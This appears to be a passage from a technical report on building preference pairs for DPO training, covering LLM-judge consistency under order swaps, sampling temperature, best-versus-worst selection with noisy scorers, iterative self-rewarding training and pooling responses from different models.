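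The Llama 2 paper reports human agreement for comparisons between finished models. Three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, and Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was towards the lower end when the two models won about equally often, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and towards the upper end when one model was clearly better. All of these comparisons were between different models, so using two models doesn't guarantee high agreement if they are about equally good.

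Comparing agreement levels across studies can be misleading. Feng and colleagues quote human agreement of 63% for MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares six models. That is slightly below the 65% for Reddit summaries from one model, but the studies differ in task, annotators and possibly how they treat ties. We can learn much about the effect of the pairs only from differences within a study, where the same people judge under the same rules.

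### Language-model judges that change their minds

Researchers can test a language-model judge by showing it the same two responses in both orders. A consistent judge picks the same response both times. Feng and colleagues ran this test on thirteen models, using all 650 questions and the same two sets of answers as for the students. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted, counting a change from a win to a tie as a conflict.

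| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Students (a different person for each order) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All thirteen judges were less consistent on answers from one model than on answers from six, usually by a factor of about three. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent judge in both sets, but it contradicted itself more often on one model's answers than Llama-3.1-8B did on answers from six. The students' row compares two people, while the other rows compare each model with itself, so it is not a fair benchmark for the models.

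The result doesn't seem to depend on how Gemini-2.5-Flash writes. When Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a model of similar ability, write all six answers instead, the conflict rate for one judge went from 38.8% to 38.6%.

Mathematics was an exception. Claude-3-Haiku gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders on 36.7% of maths pairs from six models but only 29.2% of pairs from one model. This may be because two correct solutions are easy to recognise as a tie, and a judge that calls a tie in both orders counts as consistent. If so, order tests miss some near-ties on prompts with one right answer.

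Language models judge close pairs less consistently even when people wrote the texts, so the inconsistency on those pairs can't come from a shared source model. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six language models judge which of two school texts was easier to read. Teachers had already compared texts in the collection, and their comparisons were used to measure the gap between any two. When the two texts were swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the widest quarter. The other five judges showed the same pattern, as did all six on a second collection, made up of student essays.

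The weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. Whenever its two verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the first text both times. If a developer shuffles the order and asks such a judge once, its labels on close pairs are nearly random. A ranking of all the texts built from its verdicts in both orders still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, because the judge did better on pairs that were further apart. Brocai and Becker conclude that an overall flip rate depends on how many close pairs a test contains as well as how good the judge is. For the same reason, a judge tested on pairs from different models may be less reliable when it labels pairs from one model.

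A flip suggests that a label is unreliable, but verdicts that don't flip can also be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. The judges flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. On those pairs, their original verdicts matched the reference 47–51% of the time, no better than guessing. On pairs where they didn't flip, their verdicts matched it only 60–69% of the time.

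Asking the same question again wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a sample of 100 pairs, with random sampling switched off, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47. Discarding every pair on which a judge changes its verdict after a swap would remove many worthless labels, but with judges like these, about a third of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

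## What do temperature and picking the best and worst of many samples change?

A developer who wants wider quality gaps without using a second model can sample at a higher temperature, or draw several responses and pair the best with the worst. Raising the temperature within the usual range widens the gaps only a little. Pairing the best with the worst widens them a lot, but by less than the difference in scores, because the scorer that picks the two responses makes errors.

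### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes responses vary more, so the spread $s$ goes up. It usually lowers average quality, because a long response gives the model many chances to pick a bad token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being damaging, about 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one damaging token. At 0.3%, about 78% do.

When two responses are sampled at the same temperature, a lower average quality makes the winner worse but doesn't narrow the gap between them. Drawing more samples makes up for some of this. The best of ten responses lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so a higher temperature improves it whenever the standard deviation grows by more than about two thirds of the drop in the average.

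Meta studied this trade-off in Llama 2 by drawing up to 100 responses per prompt at several temperatures and recording the highest reward. The best temperature changed during training. For the chat model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling between 10 and 100 responses. RLHF had probably shifted probability toward the tokens that were already most likely. If tuning multiplies every difference between token scores by 1.25, a temperature of 1.25 restores the original probabilities. The same temperature can therefore produce very different amounts of variety in two models.

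Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on reward margins in *InCo-DPO*. They sampled five responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9B, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Each response began with a few tokens from a stronger model, so the pairs were not purely on-policy. The last column gives the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions.

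| Temperature | Average reward | Reward margin | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The margin grew by 9%, and the average reward barely changed. If the true spread grew in the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.55, near-ties among randomly chosen pairs would fall only from 43% to 40%. Wang and colleagues think responses at temperature 0.5 were too alike and those at 0.8 contained too many low-probability tokens. They may be right, but a two-point difference on 805 prompts could also be chance.

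*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that lowering the temperature to about 0.9 improved the trained Gemma-2-2B model, apparently because the losing responses became harder to tell from the winners. Below that temperature, the two responses became nearly indistinguishable and training got worse. The threshold varied between models.

A higher temperature doesn't always lower average quality. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a model on continuing Shakespearean sonnets and found the lowest average score at a temperature of 0.5 and the highest at around 1.5. The score measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the reference text, which is a crude way to judge a sonnet. The experiment used top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.9, which limits each step to the smallest set of tokens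 whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. This excludes most of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise allow, so temperatures from studies with different cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

Raising the temperature for only part of a response may also help. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a method in which a model samples a statement of intent at a high temperature, then writes the rest at a lower one. In the paper's DPO experiments, this method gave higher rewards than using a single temperature at the same level of diversity, by more than 25% at some of the highest diversity levels. But the paper measured diversity by overlap in wording, which is a form of text distance, so the result doesn't show that quality gaps widened.

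### Two temperatures in one pair

A developer could also sample one response at a low temperature and the other at a high one. The normal model from earlier covers this case, because the two temperatures act like two models with different averages and spreads.

Suppose low-temperature responses have a spread of 0.4, while high-temperature responses have a spread of 0.7 and are worse by 0.3 on average. Near-ties then make up 53% of pairs with two low-temperature responses, 32% of pairs with two high-temperature responses, and 36% of mixed pairs. Mixing temperatures therefore produces fewer near-ties than sampling both responses at the low temperature, but more than sampling both at the high temperature. Mixed pairs would have the fewest near-ties only if the high-temperature responses were worse by more than about 0.5 on average.

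In this example's mixed pairs, the response sampled at the lower temperature is better about 65% of the time, so a reward model could learn to penalise traces of high-temperature sampling, such as odd word choices, instead of learning what makes an answer good. Meta varied the temperature when it collected pairs for Llama 2, but it also used two variants of the model, so its data don't isolate the effect of temperature.

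### The best against the worst

In best-against-worst selection, a developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. If the scores are perfect, the expected gap between the two is the expected range of $n$ draws.

To calculate it, take any value $x$. It lies between the lowest and highest draw unless all $n$ draws fall below it or all $n$ fall above it. For standard normal draws, the probability that it lies between them is $1-\Phi(x)^n-(1-\Phi(x))^n$, and integrating over $x$ gives the expected range:

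$$R_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-\Phi(x)^n-\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)^n\Big]\,dx .$$

If response quality is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst samples is 1.13 standard deviations for two samples, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected gaps are 0.56, 1.16 and 1.54. When a perfect scorer picks the best and worst of five samples, about 2% of the selected pairs are near-ties, compared with 43% of random pairs from the same model.

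Going from five samples to ten doubles the compute but widens the gap by only a third. Wang and colleagues found that training results also levelled off, with five samples giving the best balance between compute and performance. Selection also can't produce a wide gap when all the responses to a prompt have similar scores. On a prompt with a spread of 0.1, the best and worst of five differ by only 0.23 on average. The pair with the widest gap isn't necessarily the best one to train on, since Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scored response is a poor choice of loser.

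### How scorer errors inflate the margin

Real scorers make errors, so we can write a response's score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and $E$ is the scorer's error, with mean zero and standard deviation $v$. We assume that $Q$ and $E$ are normal and independent. The scores then have variance $s^2+v^2$, so the expected margin between the highest and lowest score is $R_n\sqrt{s^2+v^2}$.

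A response can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and usually it is some of both. The expected quality of a response with score $S$ is

$$E[Q\mid S] = \mu + \rho\,(S-\mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The selection uses nothing but the scores, so the same formula applies to the highest and the lowest. Subtracting one from the other gives

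$$E[\text{true gap}] = \rho\, R_n\sqrt{s^2+v^2} = \frac{R_n\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}} .$$

If the errors vary as much as true quality, with $s = v = 0.5$, then $\rho$ is one half. With five samples, the expected margin is $2.33 \times 0.707 = 1.64$ and the expected true gap is 0.82, so error accounts for the other half of the margin.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap, perfect scorer | Expected margin, noisy scorer | Expected true gap, noisy scorer |
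|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Drawing more samples widens the true gap between the best and worst responses, but the inflated proportion of the measured gap stays the same. Picking from ten responses with noisy scores produces a smaller true gap than picking from five with perfect scores.

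*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. The paper notes that this shrinkage matches the breeder's equation. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, because some of the parents' extra weight wasn't heritable.

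### Why a wide margin can carry a wrong label

In the example above, the true gap for a pair with a margin of 1.64 has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap therefore has a 5% chance of being negative, in which case the scorer has labelled the worse response as the winner.

Margins also vary from pair to pair. Across all the pairs this scorer would select from five samples, about 8% are mislabeled and about 22% are near-ties. Selection is still worthwhile, because the same scorer would mislabel 25% of random pairs. But anyone who took the scores at face value would expect only 2% of the selected pairs to be near-ties.

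These figures assume that errors follow a normal curve. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines selection when a small share of scores contains much more extreme errors. With enough candidates, these errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection, leaving the top-scoring response no better than average. The loss is small when there are few candidates. If one score in a hundred is affected, the paper's bound implies that the expected quality of the top-scoring response out of five falls by at most 5% of the full range of possible quality. A developer who checks a scorer on five samples per prompt could easily miss a problem that becomes serious at several hundred.

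### What a second scorer adds

If a second scorer has independent errors and wasn't used to pick the extremes, its errors don't systematically favour the winner or count against the loser. Its average margin on the selected pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true gap. In the example, the average margin would be 1.64 with the first scorer and 0.82 with the second, so half of the first margin would be error.

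The developer can also use the second scorer to filter pairs. If it is as noisy as the first, it will reverse the order on about 19% of the selected pairs. Dropping those cuts the share of wrong labels from 8% to just under 4%, but nearly three quarters of the discarded labels were right. Alternatively, the developer can average the two scores before selecting, which raises the expected true gap from 0.82 to 0.95 without discarding any pairs.

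All of this depends on the scorers' errors being independent, which is hard to arrange. For example, two reward models trained on similar data may both overrate long answers. If the two scorers share half of their error variance, the second scorer's average margin will be 1.23 on pairs whose true gap is 0.82. *Whether or Where?* uses four open reward models to score the same candidates. Three of them belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so I would not count them as three independent scorers.

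### Two recipes from 2026

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs for a family of open Japanese models. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and they paired the highest-rated response with the lowest.

They then kept a pair only if the winner scored above 6 and the scores differed by at least 2 points. The limits were looser for safety prompts, which were scored on a five-point scale. To limit length bias, they also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These two filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models.

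The two-point minimum removes pairs that the judge rated similarly. But it relies on the same ratings that were used to pick the pair, so a pair in which gpt-oss-120b badly underrated a good response will pass easily. The length filter doesn't depend on the ratings and targets a known source of error, though it also removes pairs in which the longer answer was better.

The number of surviving pairs varied a lot with how long the model reasoned before answering. On a set of Japanese school maths problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort and 478 at high effort. This is probably because more reasoning made all four answers correct more often, which left no worse answer to pair with a better one, although the number of prompts at each level may also have differed.

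*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also uses four candidates per prompt, but at a temperature of 0.7. It adds variety by generating two of the four responses from a prompt that demands extreme detail. Its ranking combines ratings from Gemini 3.5 Flash with the language of the model's reasoning and the length of the text, whereas Liu and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length.

### Letting the number of samples vary

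Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on prompts where the responses barely differ. *BEACON* starts with three responses and uses their rewards to estimate the average and spread of rewards for that prompt. It then calculates how much further sampling is expected to raise the best reward, and stops when that gain no longer outweighs a preset penalty per sample.

The paper tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems over seven rounds of DPO. One version drew 16 responses to every prompt, while an adaptive version drew between 3 and 16. Both paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The two versions had comparable accuracy, and the adaptive one needed fewer samples as the rounds went on.

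However, the fixed version ranked responses by the reward model's score alone, while the adaptive version adjusted that score according to whether the final answer was correct. Knowing which answers were correct may have made up for some of the missing samples.

The stopping rule is also designed to find a high best reward, not a wide gap. When it updates its estimates, it replaces extremely low rewards with the current average, although those responses would make the widest pairs. It also tends to stop early when the spread is small, and having fewer samples makes an already narrow gap narrower. Three samples with a spread of 0.1 give an expected gap of 0.17, while 16 samples with a spread of 1 give 3.5. To avoid near-ties, a developer would do better to drop many of the prompts on which sampling stops early than to train on their pairs.

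## Do pairs become harder to judge as training is repeated?

Pairs probably become harder to judge as training is repeated, if the prompts and the judge stay the same. Annotators for Llama 2 rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal as the model improved, and in one self-training experiment the score gap between winning and losing responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds. But neither study measured how many labels were wrong, and the gap can widen again if the prompts change.

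### The training loop

Iterative DPO repeats four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have a judge pick a winner and a loser.
3. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Go back to the first step with the newly trained model.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of repeated training in which each round produces a whole new dataset and the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next. Online DPO runs the same steps on small batches, so the pairs always come from a very recent version of the model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses online DPO to compare random with active selection of pairs, but keeps the starting model as the reference throughout.

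In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the method discards pairs with equal scores.

### Why the gaps might shrink

The argument that this loop ends in near-ties goes as follows:

1. Training makes bad responses rarer.
2. With fewer bad responses, quality varies less from one response to the next.
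3. Two responses to the same prompt are therefore closer in quality.
4. The closer they are, the nearer each label comes to a coin flip.

In the normal model from earlier, if the spread $s$ falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, near-ties among random pairs rise from 23% to 43% to 75%, and mislabels rise from 27% to 37% to 43%.

Kim and colleagues prove that responses converge in a very simple setting. Each response is a single number, its quality falls with the square of its distance from an ideal answer, and the model's responses follow a normal curve with variance $\sigma_0^2$. After $t$ rounds of perfect training, the variance is

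$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{1 + ct}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_0^2}{\beta}.$$

If $c = 1$, the variance halves after one round and falls to a quarter after three. The spread in quality shrinks at least as fast.

This result depends on quality having an upper limit. Without one, bad responses can become rarer while the spread in quality stays the same. The best model under DPO's training objective weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its quality. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, this weighting raises the average by $s^2/\beta$ but leaves $s$ unchanged, because very good responses become more common as bad ones become rarer.

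Whether the spread in response quality falls depends mainly on its skewness, $\gamma$. A small training step that raises average quality by $\delta$ standard deviations multiplies the variance by about $1 + \gamma\delta$. All four prompts examined in *Revisiting scaling laws* had negative skewness. With a skewness of −0.5, an improvement of half a standard deviation would cut the variance by a quarter and the standard deviation by about 13%. The quality gaps between responses should therefore shrink on prompts like these, but fairly slowly.

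On prompts with one right answer, training can make pairs easier to judge before it makes them harder. In the earlier example, near-ties were least common when the model solved a problem about half the time, so a model that starts out failing most problems will at first produce a larger share of clear pairs as it improves.

There is better evidence that small gaps make labels unreliable. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a 2022 result that reward-model accuracy roughly follows $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$, where $\rho$ is the reward margin, for models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters. At a margin of 0.1, the formula gives an accuracy of 52.5%. But this assumes that the judge doesn't get better at telling responses apart as training is repeated.

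### Ratings during the training of Llama 2

The main human evidence comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which reports more than 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks, the share of pairs in which annotators rated one response "negligibly better" or were unsure increased "dramatically", while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The paper attributes this to better models, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses.

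That explanation is plausible, but a lot else changed between the first batch and the last:

| | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 249,356 |
| Average tokens per example | 547 | 1,008 |
| Average tokens per response | 159 | 259 |
| Average turns per dialogue | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Meta hired more annotators along the way, and the new ones may have used the rating scale differently. Longer texts also take more effort to compare, so some annotators may have marked "unsure" because they missed a difference. (The paper also mentions a deliberate move to more multi-turn conversations, but the average number of turns fell to 3.6 by the eighth batch before recovering.)

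The prompts also got harder. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and work up to complex ones, and responses to the later prompts received lower reward scores. If harder prompts always widened the difference in quality between responses, there should have been fewer close pairs. Either the models improved enough to outweigh this effect, or many of the harder prompts produced two responses that failed in similar ways.

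Safety data may also have contributed. In 18% of safety comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was not, while in 47% both were safe. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe response are the easiest to judge, and they presumably became less common as the models became safer. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of safety pairs rated "significantly better", but only 55.3% of those rated "negligibly better" or unsure.

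The two responses in each pair also came from different variants of the model. Meta trained first by fine-tuning on the best of many samples and later added reinforcement learning, so these were not on-policy DPO pairs. The ratings are good evidence that annotators saw more near-ties over time, but they don't show how often pairs were mislabeled or how much of the change came from repeated training.

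Nor did the closer pairs make the data useless. Reward-model accuracy was still improving with more data at the end of collection.

### A ninefold fall in the score gap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the gap between winning and losing responses in each round, in a setting closer to the argument. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on pairs that it generated and scored itself, with 5,000 new prompts in each round. GPT-4o-mini then scored the winners and losers from every round, so all rounds had the same judge. The average difference between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

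The spread of quality may have shrunk by less than ninefold. When a model picks its own best and worst responses, a narrower spread reduces the true gap directly and also makes the model worse at finding the extremes, because its judging errors are larger relative to the real differences. Suppose the spread and the judge's error both start at 0.5 and the model chooses from seven responses. If the error stays at 0.5, the true gap shrinks ninefold when the spread falls to about 0.14, a factor of only 3.5. The share of pairs labelled in the wrong order would rise from 5% to about 30%.

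That 30% is inferred from assumed starting values, because Wang and colleagues did not check the labels against people's choices. The scoring scale may also explain part of the shrinkage. It stops at five points, so two very good responses can both score near the top even if one is clearly better.

The paper argues that DPO's updates vanish as the two responses converge, causing training to collapse. But the ordinary self-rewarding model kept improving, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over the four rounds. Either the gaps between the responses were still large enough to learn from, or the win rate rose for reasons other than quality.

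### Did the labels get worse?

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring label accuracy. A model trained with DPO can be used to judge a response in two ways: by prompting it to score the response, or by calculating the reward implied by how much training has changed the response's probability. In self-rewarding runs with Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

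From the start, the two judges agreed no more often than they would by chance, which is half the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them was right only half the time. That was probably the prompted judge, which scored only about 50% on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known answers. This is evidence that the labels were bad, but not that they got worse because the pairs got closer.

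RewardBench uses the same pairs every time, so any change in accuracy on it must come from the judge. For the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on pairs where the two internal judges agreed gradually fell over the rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, but rose when Zhou and colleagues trained the judges to agree with each other. Labels can therefore get worse even if the pairs get no harder.

Their comparison of judges points the same way. The table gives Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

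| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Internal judges trained to agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

All three runs sampled responses from the current model. If near-ties had been the main obstacle, they should have hindered the separate reward model too, although a better judge can also use smaller differences between responses.

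Wang, He and colleagues (2024) combine the two explanations in *CREAM*. They argue that a self-rewarding model has to choose between responses of similar quality, and that the resulting errors build up because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes. Their method compares the current model's ranking of the responses with the previous version's, and relies less on labels where the two rankings conflict. They hypothesize that this accumulation of errors is why gains fade in small models.

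*TPMM-DPO* (2026) tested how repeated errors affect iterative DPO by corrupting a fixed share of the labels in each round. With clean labels, the win rate rose from 58.2% to 63.9% over the rounds, but with a noise ratio of 0.7 it fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. Because the noise level was fixed in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether noise normally grows from round to round, and few real datasets are likely to be that noisy.

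### New prompts and better judges

Shrinking gains are often the first sign of a problem, but they can occur without bad labels. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), successive rounds on the same prompts brought gains of 17.5%, 4.9%, 3.1% and 0.5%. The method labels responses by whether they reach the known correct answer, so its labels don't become random when the reasoning in two responses is closely matched.

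*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) suggests that the model runs out of useful problems as it improves, because more problems become too easy while the hardest ones still produce no correct solution to use as a winner. The remedy was to add a new fifth of the problem set in each round, and performance then improved consistently. This supports the idea that fresh prompts can restore the spread, at least when some are moderately difficult for the current model.

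Iterative training can level off even when each round uses new prompts. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) split its prompts across three rounds, and ordinary iterative DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4%. The paper's own training method reached 41.4%, 43.5% and 46.6% in the same setting, so the plateau depended partly on how the model learned from its pairs.

A better judge could also offset smaller gaps, because the spread $s$ is larger when the judge is more discerning. If the responses become half as varied and the judge becomes twice as discerning, the labels are as accurate as before. Human judges can't become twice as discerning every few weeks, but developers can retrain or replace an automated judge.

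Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest models before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar kinds of response. For a similar reason, Meta-Rewarding, a method covered in the survey, trains the model to judge responses as well as write them. A judge that doesn't keep up with the model being trained can also give a false impression of progress. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model, some trained models won more than 90% of the comparisons it judged, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

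### Pairing different versions of the model

Another way to keep a quality gap between the two responses is to take one from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the first version has a spread of 0.5, and the current version has a spread of 0.25 and is better by 1.5 on average. Near-ties then make up 75% of random pairs from the current version, but only about 2.5% of pairs with one response from each version.

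*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* builds on this idea. The current model and the initial model each generate seven responses, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the loser. A round of DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more responses. If the best of these beats the existing winner, it becomes the new winner. The current model then trains on the upgraded pairs.

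After two such rounds, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used a similar amount of computation. Most of the gain came from the old losers, since a version without the future model reached 25.7% in four rounds. The gain was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had a win rate of 38.7% instead of 35.6%.

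Some of this improvement may come from having more responses to choose from. Even if the two versions were equally good, taking the loser from 14 responses instead of 7 would widen the expected gap by about 13%. The paper's results don't separate this effect from the difference between versions.

Old responses have drawbacks too. If the current model no longer makes the mistakes they contain, learning to avoid them adds little. They also aren't always worse than newer ones. The third version of Llama 2's chat model was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, and Meta responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to its training data. Automatically labelling the newer response as the winner would have reinforced that decline.

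*TPMM-DPO* instead merges earlier versions of the model into the reference model. With a noise ratio of 0.3, its win rate in the second round was 58.9%, compared with 53.2% for ordinary iterative DPO. Merging makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, but it doesn't make the pairs easier to judge.

*Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes a method that deliberately narrows the quality gap between the paired responses as training is repeated. It prompts the model for a worse response, then makes that response progressively better in later rounds. The reasoning is that a model that has learned the obvious differences gains little from seeing them again. The prompt determines which response should lose, so no judge has to choose between two close responses, but the label is wrong whenever the model fails to write a worse response on request.

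## What changes when the two responses come from different models?

The two responses commonly come from different models, and pairing a model with its own earlier version is a mild form of this practice. Using different models usually widens the quality gap between the responses, so labels should be more accurate. It also adds differences in style and fills the training data with text that the model being trained would seldom write. In an experiment on 60,000 prompts, models generally improved more when both responses in a pair came from the same model. But part of that advantage came from how the pairs were selected, and for two of the three models trained, the best single source of responses was the model itself.

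### How developers build a pooled dataset

A pooled dataset contains responses from many models to a shared set of prompts. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and collected one response to each instruction from four different models, drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then read all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

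The labels therefore come from ratings rather than direct comparisons. Four responses make six pairs, which would give about 384,000 pairs in total. The paper reports 340,025, and the missing 11% may be pairs with equal ratings.

Every UltraFeedback pair compares responses from two different models, but some pairs are still hard to judge. The 17 models form 136 pairings, some between models of very different quality and some between models that are nearly equal. Suppose the quality of each model's responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the models' average quality has a standard deviation of 1. The quality gap between responses from two randomly chosen models then has a variance of $2 \times (0.25 + 1) = 2.5$, and 20% of pairs are near-ties, compared with 43% when one model is sampled twice. If the standard deviation of the models' averages is only 0.5, 31% of pairs are near-ties.

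Three students also compared 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, choosing either response or a tie. Any two students agreed on about 56% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with each student on about 60%. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would give 33% agreement. Most of the pairs came from other test sets, so we can't determine from these figures how many UltraFeedback labels are wrong.

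Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, updated the recipe for a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. Their pool has 22 outside models, again with four responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rates the responses. They take the response with the highest average rating as the winner and pick the loser at random from those rated lower. With perfect ratings and normally distributed quality, the winner and loser would differ in quality by about 1.37 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for a random pair and 2.06 for the best of four against the worst.

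Some of the Tulu 3 pairs include a response from the model in training. The paper calls these pairs on-policy, but the other response comes from an outside model, so this report counts them as cross-model pairs. They make up 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. Lambert and colleagues found that including such pairs improved average benchmark performance over using outside models alone.

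In a test of how much the judge mattered, five language models labelled responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The models trained on those labels had average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3. We would expect this if most pairs had quality gaps wide enough for any competent judge to see, although 10,000 prompts may also be too few to reveal a difference.

Lambert and colleagues made 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 from UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, but average performance stayed about the same. Adding new prompts did help. The pool also needs updating as models improve. Training on the new mix instead of UltraFeedback gained 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests this is because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the larger one.

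### How alike are different models' responses?

A pool of models would add little if they all wrote much the same answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 responses per model to each question. They measured how far apart two responses were in 25 ways, for pairs from the same model, pairs from different models, and random pairs that could also answer different questions.

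Responses from different models were nearly as close in overall meaning as two samples from one model. The average embedding distance was 0.10 within a model, 0.18 between models and 0.90 for random pairs of unrelated responses. Wording differed more, and formatting habits differed most. The average distance in header use was 0.08 within a model, 0.40 between models and 0.51 for random pairs. Opening lines differed almost as much between models (0.32) as in random pairs (0.36), compared with 0.07 within a model.

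The difference in length matters most for labels. Two responses from the same model differed by 486 characters on average, and two from different models by 1,511, about three times as much. If judges favour long answers, this larger difference can make votes less evenly split without making the labels more accurate, as the earlier example of a length bonus showed.

These habits are diverging. In five model families tracked from 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between different models' opening lines rose by 85%, but embedding distance fell by 10%. A pool assembled today probably contains more recognisable house styles than one from 2024, but more similar content.

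Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had no significant correlation with people's ratings of how alike two responses were in form. An embedding-based measure of text distance would therefore miss much of the stylistic difference that a second model introduces. The study measured likeness, not quality, so its results don't show how many cross-model pairs are near-ties.

### One source or two, on 60,000 prompts

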